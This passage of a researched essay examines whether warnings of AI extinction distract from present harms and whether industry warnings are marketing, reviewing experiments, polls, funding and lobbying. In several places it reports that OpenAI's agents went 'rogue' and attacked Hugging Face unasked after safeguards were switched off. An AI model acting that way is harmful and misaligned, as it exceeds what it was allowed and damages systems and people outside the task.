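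Another example is a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks. The group asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who mention AI as aware of the danger. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share rose from 24% in an earlier survey to 34% in the latest. The post attributes the rise to faster progress in AI, the "rogue AI summer" and media attention. These all happened together, so the trend can't show how much each contributed. Events and their coverage are hard to separate even in principle, because hardly anyone saw OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face and most people could learn about it only from the news. But we can ask whether people would have worried less if the same facts had been reported less often or more calmly.

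Trends are also a poor test of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Warnings about extinction and opposition to data centres both grew in 2026, which seems to count against distraction, but opposition might have grown even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

A randomised experiment avoids these problems. Researchers assign the stories at random, so the groups of readers should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the stories probably caused the difference.

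### The Zurich experiments

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested both claims in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a company that pays volunteers to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. They questioned 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and another 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

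Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. For the capability question, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes likelihood with capability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the separate questions on likelihood and impact.

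| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
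| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of one. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

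The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6–7% of the scale's range. This is a small change in what people believe AI can do, and a person can come to think AI is more dangerous without feeling afraid.

If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates were increases, most of them too small to rule out chance. The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That fall narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence for the distraction argument. The June experiment is better evidence because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one from each category. It found a rise of 0.11, with a 95% confidence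 interval, inferred from the p-value, of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The evidence supports this claim better than the broader one in the article's title.

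One reason for caution is that a rating scale doesn't force people to choose between dangers, so someone with limited attention can still rate them all highly. Another is that most participants had probably already seen warnings about extinction in the news in 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines rather than the effect of earlier coverage.

### Longer texts, videos and campaign messages

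Longer texts seem to change opinions more than headlines or single sentences do. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave some Americans one sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity" and others one about social progress. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the first, 59% among those who read the second, and 58% among those who read neither.

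In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University had people read mock news articles of about 400 words. The article on risks, which covered everyday subjects such as schooling and surveillance, lowered people's ratings of AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, or 13% of the scale's range. An article on benefits raised the same ratings by only 0.40 points. The risk article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points.

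Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used the most alarming material. They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change, were 147,324 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. Both are very strong evidence that opinions changed, but they don't measure the size of the change. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive, and the evidence favoured no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers.

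Another 718 people in the same study read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human-like language, such as "how they think". This wording made little or no difference to their opinions, and it matters less than what a text says about the danger of AI. Critics may have good reasons for wanting reporters to stop writing as if AI had a mind, but reading such language once doesn't seem to alarm people.

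The Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people the same questions before and after showing them real articles and videos. An item from The Economist raised the median level of concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is far more than any change in the Zurich experiments, but the Observatory had no control group. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the organisers expect, so the measured rise may partly reflect politeness rather than persuasion. Hou and colleagues' Doomsday result has the same weakness.

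*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a conversation at a Harvard book event. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less, which is what one would expect if the others were learning something new. But everyone there had chosen to attend, and few news readers are that interested in the subject.

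Campaigners have also tested which messages make people want to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person did this 15 times, with 18 messages on six themes. Messages about present harms did best, with jobs first and children second, and messages about existential risk did worst. People had to choose, so they couldn't rate every message highly as they could on a rating scale. The study measured only which messages people preferred, not whether any changed their minds. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises campaigners to avoid narratives of inevitable harm.

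### How long the effects last

None of these figures measures opinion a month later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides a rough comparison from a different kind of persuasion. British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, and 36–42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the effect of the Zurich headlines faded at the same rate, the rise of 0.28 points would shrink to between 0.10 and 0.12. The remaining effect may be even smaller, since people read headlines in seconds and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

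On the other hand, people in September 2026 saw the warnings repeatedly for weeks, rather than seeing five headlines once. Repetition might keep the effect from fading or make it grow, or people might get bored. No experiment described here reproduces weeks of coverage, and that month's polls are only weak evidence of the coverage's effect.

### The distraction argument

On 14 September 2026, the day the evening news led with the danger of AI, two columnists published versions of the distraction argument. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the executives believe their warnings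 or use them as marketing.

Ball thought Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere, but cited the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that such claims may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball wanted urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright breaches and deepfakes that undermine democracy. The editors of Nature had made a similar argument in 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, quotes that line.

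Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Attention is limited. People, newsrooms and governments can deal with only so many dangers at once.
2. Stories about extinction take up a large share of that attention, and present harms would otherwise have received it.
3. When present harms get less attention, people do less about them.
4. Therefore talk of extinction leaves people less protected from present harms.

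The second premise holds only if existential risk gets a lot of coverage and that coverage replaces stories about present harms. A story about extinction that replaces one about football or the budget doesn't reduce coverage of present harms. The claim that existential risk gets a lot of coverage was hard to defend before 2025, when about 3% of AI articles mentioned an existential risk, but much easier to defend in the week that Lennard and Ball were writing.

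The Zurich experiments tested whether hearing about extinction makes readers less concerned about present harms, and apparently it doesn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

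People may also be able to act on fewer issues than they can worry about. Someone could worry about deepfakes as much as ever but spend a free evening writing to Congress about superintelligence instead, and that choice wouldn't be visible in ratings of risk.

Ball also described how coverage can distract from the question of who is to blame. Reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", but he cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. Readers who picture a disobedient machine may overlook the company's carelessness. Hou and colleagues' study asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility people gave to developers after the Doomsday packet. But the scenarios were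 invented, and one was about a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, so people may judge a real break-in differently.

### Newsrooms

Newsrooms have a commercial reason to prefer frightening stories. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* gives some examples. A Guardian writer reported in 2023 that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios. An essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

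These examples show that alarming stories draw more attention than hopeful ones. The distraction argument depends on extinction also drawing more attention than present harms, and the evidence for that is mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the best-known warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after those warnings too, until August 2025, when press reports about teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots raised them. That was a year before Coxon's post, though, and the pattern may have changed since.

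Television bulletins have the least space, so a few minutes on extinction must replace other news. Elsewhere, warnings about extinction can give people an occasion to raise other subjects. Lennard's and Ball's columns about present harms appeared when they did because extinction was in the news, and in 2023 Kamala Harris used the first day of the Bletchley summit to talk about faulty algorithms.

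### Legislators and funders

The best evidence that news can crowd out government action comes from outside AI. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games don't make a disaster less serious, so they probably pushed it out of the news. This supports the premises that attention is limited and that governments do less about a problem when it gets less attention. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI, which might examine whether bills on deepfakes or biased algorithms stall in weeks when warnings of extinction dominate the news.

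Writers who say that governments have been distracted mostly point to the bodies and laws those governments have created. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political energy "clusters around future, speculative systems", and cites a British taskforce on extreme risks that is now part of the AI Security Institute. It also criticizes the European Union's AI Act for having a section on risks from future models, while acknowledging that the Act tries to regulate present harms too. A law that covers both is poor evidence that attention to future risks has displaced attention to present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords said apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, but this warning doesn't show that policymakers have been distracted.

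Present harms don't automatically get more attention when extinction gets less. After the hosts of the 2025 Paris summit gave safety less attention, JD Vance's attack on heavy regulation took many of the headlines. Present harms compete for coverage with promises of growth as well as warnings of doom, and those promises can affect policy too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which hopeful messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI.

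Whether the two causes compete also depends on the remedy. Outside inspectors with access to a company's systems could look for both biased decisions and rogue agents. The slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed might also help Lennard's cause, because slower development could mean fewer new data centres. But safeguards against superintelligence won't compensate artists whose work companies copied, and the time a legislative committee spends on one bill leaves less for others.

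Whether AI safety takes money from work on present harms also depends on what donors would have funded otherwise. Freethink reports that donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety. If they had never heard of superintelligence, many might have funded malaria nets or work on pandemics rather than research on present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms. Competition for money is more plausible where one official divides a fixed AI research budget.

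*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to a related claim, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and faster development then made people worry about extinction. It concedes that people could cause some distraction if they speak only about systems that don't yet exist and explicitly play down current harms, as could executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation.

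Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that people should stop talking about extinction. A driver who looks up from the fuel gauge at a child in the road pays less attention to the fuel, but is right to look up. *Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Ball thinks the danger of extinction is a fantasy, so for him any attention it takes from fraud is wasted, while Hubinger takes the danger seriously. Evidence about newsrooms and legislatures could show how much attention present harms lose, but Ball and Hubinger would still disagree about whether the loss was worth it.

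## Whether warnings of extinction are marketing

Critics who think extinction gets too much attention often say this is because the AI industry benefits from the fear. They may mean that companies stoke fear to make their products look powerful or to win rules that shut out rivals, or that people at these companies sincerely hold an ideology that journalists fail to examine. These three charges need different evidence. Companies have used the dangers of AI in their publicity, but marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole, because many people with nothing to sell have also given them.

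### What criti-hype means

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel was complaining about academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and then condemned the companies for them. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors, by which he means the exaggerated claim that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things. Critics who warn the public about this power have accepted Meta's claim.

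Vinsel used "criti-hype" to accuse critics of being gullible, but by 2026 some writers were using it to accuse companies of exaggerating. Jones defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", and Seymour applies it to an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity. In both senses the claim has to be exaggerated, so an accurate warning about a dangerous product isn't criti-hype.

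### The three charges

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic claims "a tried-and-true way to build market hype". Her readers had asked what an industry could gain by saying it was working towards human extinction. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, gives the usual answer in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, which is that investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars want to own the most powerful technology in history. An AI that could end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. Serazio thinks the same warning can be both true and an advertisement.

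In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode distinguishes between engineers "spooked by their own algorithmic card tricks" and executives who hope to frighten lawmakers into passing laws that the executives get to write. Bode expects those laws to permit surveillance and pollution and to hinder smaller and foreign competitors. Tenbarge also thinks the warnings are meant to influence regulation.

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) attributes the founding of the AI companies to an ideology called TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping beliefs including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Torres argues that believers want a superintelligence to help create new posthuman species that will colonise the universe, and that they founded the companies for this purpose rather than to make money. Torres,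 who belonged to the movement for ten years, wants every journalist who covers AI safety to be able to explain it.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that it now seems to believe this myth.

The accusations conflict in places. If the founders were pursuing a vision, marketing can't be the original reason for their warnings, although Torres says profit has become important since ChatGPT's release. Bode also thinks the killer superintelligence is fiction, whereas Torres thinks a superintelligence that did just what these companies wanted would probably cause human extinction. An article that quoted both as "sceptics" would hide one of the biggest disagreements in the debate.

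### The marketing argument

The charge that the warnings are marketing has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The people who warn of extinction gain from doing so.
2. Their claims lack evidence.
3. The gain explains the claims.
4. Therefore the warnings are marketing, and the public can ignore them.

#### Do the speakers gain?

The clearest case of a company using fear in an advertisement is a commercial Anthropic aired during a World Cup quarterfinal in July 2026. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a burning house, a voice asking who will "hit the brakes", and a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions". The commercial used the danger of AI to promote Anthropic as trustworthy more than as powerful. An earlier campaign also presented Claude as a safe choice (Axios, *Anthropic launches first brand campaign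 for Claude*, 2025).

An older case fits Tenbarge's charge better. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and news outlets ran headlines calling it too dangerous to release. Nine months later OpenAI released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company's caution may have been sincere, but it also brought wide publicity to a modest text generator.

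Most AI advertising doesn't use fear. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies presumably choose the messages they expect to sell their products, so they don't seem to think that warnings of extinction help sell chatbots, though such warnings could still impress investors.

When Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares in October 2026, it warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The State of AI, a small news site, had pointed out in September that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction until its officers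 had to sign a document about it.

The signatures are only weak evidence of sincerity. American companies list risks partly to protect themselves, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed danger. The prospectus also contains some marketing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter in which the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

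#### Have the warnings helped or hurt?

If warnings work as marketing, they should improve a company's reputation or sales. The evidence is mixed, and none of it isolates the effect of a warning.

The July commercial drew mockery, including from Anthropic's rival Sam Altman, who wrote that he had thought it was satire. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study by the media-monitoring firm Carma, examined 12,000 articles from 2025. Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI companies and OpenAI 22%, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety didn't bring it substantially more positive coverage than its competitors.

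A reputation for caution can also lose a company customers. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, Nolan reported. Claude also went to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that week, though, so some consumers evidently liked the refusal. But refusing a contract is different from warning about extinction, and people who admire the refusal may still distrust the warnings.

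The September warnings don't seem to have done lasting damage to AI's image. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% at the start of October. The change may partly be chance, and people had heard other news about AI in between, including the White House accord.

The people who run AI companies remain unpopular. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in November, 33% of US adults had confidence in these leaders to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% of people aged 18 to 34 did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI in an August poll for CNBC. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of the nine executives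 in the poll, at 35%.

If the warnings are an attempt to win the public's trust, they have failed. But a business that distrusts Altman may still buy his product because it believes the product is powerful. If Tenbarge is right, warnings make AI seem more capable, but the polls didn't ask whether they do.

#### Do the claims lack evidence?

Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence because nobody knows how. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who say it schemes to survive are mistaking a description of its behaviour for a cause.

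These are serious objections to a confident prediction of doom, but they don't show that the warnings lack evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which is evidence that present systems can cause damage nobody intended, but only indirect evidence that a future one could kill everyone. A system can do harm without having goals, just as a badly wired thermostat can overheat a house. Newport's claim about what the companies can build is also a forecast, and forecasters who expected slow progress have done badly since 2025.

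Nobody has proved the danger, but many critics go too far by saying there is no evidence for it.

#### Does the gain explain the claims?

One test of this premise is whether people who don't gain from such warnings also give them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Ball reports that on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take them away. Kokotajlo now has a different stake, because he runs a research group known for its forecasts of dangerous AI, but he accepted the expected loss before he had that stake.

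The warnings are also older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and I. J. Good wrote about extinction in 1998. Users of the forum LessWrong, which began in 2009 according to New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin*, worried about AI years before companies had chatbots to advertise. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ball writes that the industry imposed the story, but he also mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI.

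The fear of AI is old, but companies could still have used it for new purposes. Seymour points out that it was part of the case for founding OpenAI, which was that if careful people didn't build AI, careless ones would. The founders probably held this belief before they started the business, and it then became part of the pitch. Seymour doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

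The theory that AI companies warn of extinction to look powerful fits Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful company, much better than it fits the industry. If the theory were right, the companies with the most to gain from AI's reputation should all give such warnings. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, complains of alarmism, and Yann LeCun dismissed the danger for years while he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

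### Do the companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulation can protect large companies because many of its costs are fixed. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. In May 2023, Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, which could have protected large companies in this way. The next month, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. A company can call for regulation in public and still lobby for mild rules.

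California's Senate Bill 1047 was a better test because companies had to take sides on an actual bill. It would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly all small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The largest companies should have supported rules that would shut out small rivals, but they did not support this bill.

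A slowdown wouldn't be an obvious way to shut out rivals either. Bode quotes a post from earlier in 2026 in which Anthropic worried that slowing down might let "the least cautious actors catch up". He thinks the post was "fantasy fluff" and that headlines turned it into a call for a pause. He has a point, because Anthropic said only that a slower pace would be good if everyone could agree on it. Limits on the leaders can help the companies behind them, but extreme limits could hurt all of them. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* reports Bostrom as saying that the world might ban AI if fear of it keeps growing.

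So the charge fits some proposals and not others. The way to check it is to read who would have to comply.

### The charge of ideology

Torres is right that a source's hopes matter. If an executive who talks about making AI go well also wants people to upload their minds to computers, readers should know that, because they may not share his idea of "well".

The TESCREAL ideology explains the fear less convincingly. Torres writes that an existential risk essentially means anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia. Bostrom's 2002 definition includes the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but it also includes extinction, which people can object to without any theory about colonising space. Hinton has no known connection with transhumanism, and most worried members of the public have probably never heard of TESCREAL.

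Torres (2026) writes in *AI Safety, Explained* that the publicity for Coxon's resignation "appears to be" a coordinated effort by people in the movement. If it was, that would not be unusual, since trade unions and hospitals coordinate publicity too. Coordination would matter if Coxon or his helpers had hidden it or presented a campaign as spontaneous.

### Why a motive still matters

Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fires, but house fires are still a real danger. But the motive does affect how much a listener should learn from hearing the claim.

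Suppose a reader gives some danger a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. An insider with nothing to gain would warn of it 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. A salesman who profits from alarm would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. His warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the reader's estimate should rise to about 14%.

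A warning from someone with something to sell is much weaker evidence than a disinterested one, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. It is a mistake to conclude that the warning is false because the speaker had a motive to give it. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from someone who profits when people stay calm.

A reporter with time for only two interviews should therefore look for people who speak against their own interests. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for superintelligence is stronger evidence than a general warning from its press office. Reporters don't usually choose sources this way. In Carma's study, chief executives accounted for 43% of the leading commentators in AI coverage.

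### Who pays for reassurance, and who pays for alarm

People who say that AI is safe often have money in it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote an essay, published by the firm, promising that AI would improve everything from medicines to technology for reaching the stars. He dismissed AI safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers". His firm invests in AI companies, which gives him a financial interest in promoting optimism about AI.

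In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. It has spent against politicians who favour stricter state laws, including Alex Bores, who sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Its leaders say they want one national set of rules instead of fifty. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a US campaign group on the other side (unconnected with the London pollster of a similar name). Both AI companies therefore have allies in the argument about whether the public should be afraid.

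The think tank paper *The AI technopanic and its effects* examines the incentives behind alarm and accuses some critics of "threat inflation". It also concedes that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats", which some people who use the word "panic" do not accept.

Much of the money for campaigns about extinction comes from a few rich donors. Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. The institute says the gift was unconditional. Its polls and open letters have since led to many headlines.

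Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports a large share of AI safety research. NBC News has told readers when the centre supports one of its reporters. According to the centre, donors have no say in what its journalists write. *Future Perfect*, a section of the news site Vox, has taken money from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, and tells readers the foundation has no editorial input. In 2022 it also accepted a grant from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose businesses had put about $500 million into Anthropic. After his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Vox disclosed the grant and paused the project it funded.

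AI companies pay news organisations as well. OpenAI has licensing agreements with the Associated Press, Vox's parent company and many others, and its agreement with Axios helped pay for new local newsrooms in four cities. Axios discloses the agreement and says it has editorial independence. The agreement is relevant when Axios reports on Anthropic, though there is no public sign that the money affected its stories. The New York Times has an opposing interest, because it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023.

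Donors can influence coverage even when promises of independence are kept. A donor who funds an AI reporter and never reads a draft has still helped decide that the newsroom will have one, and will probably publish more articles about AI. Finding out whether the money also changes what the articles say would require comparing funded reporters with unfunded colleagues on the same beat.

The critics also have financial interests, though much smaller ones. Tenbarge's explanation of why companies push doom is for paying subscribers. Bode opened his attack on lazy journalism with a request for subscriptions. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announced plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute and invited funders to get in touch. These interests don't refute the critics, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't refute Hubinger.

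### Questions for any source

A reporter can put the same questions to an alarmed researcher, a cheerful investor and a scornful columnist.

1. What do you gain if people believe you, and what do you lose? The answer should cover shares, grants, book sales and subscriptions as well as salary.
2. Did you say this before you had the job or the investment?
3. Do you tell investors and regulators the same thing you are telling me? Prospectuses and lobbying records often make this easy to check.
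4. What exactly do you expect, by when, and what would change your mind? "AI is just hype" needs an answer to this as much as "AI could kill us all" does.
5. What evidence can somebody outside your organisation examine?
6. Which law do you want, and would it apply to you?
7. Who pays for your work, and could they have stopped you from saying this?
8. Who agrees with you although it is against their interest? If the source can name someone, that is probably the person to call next.
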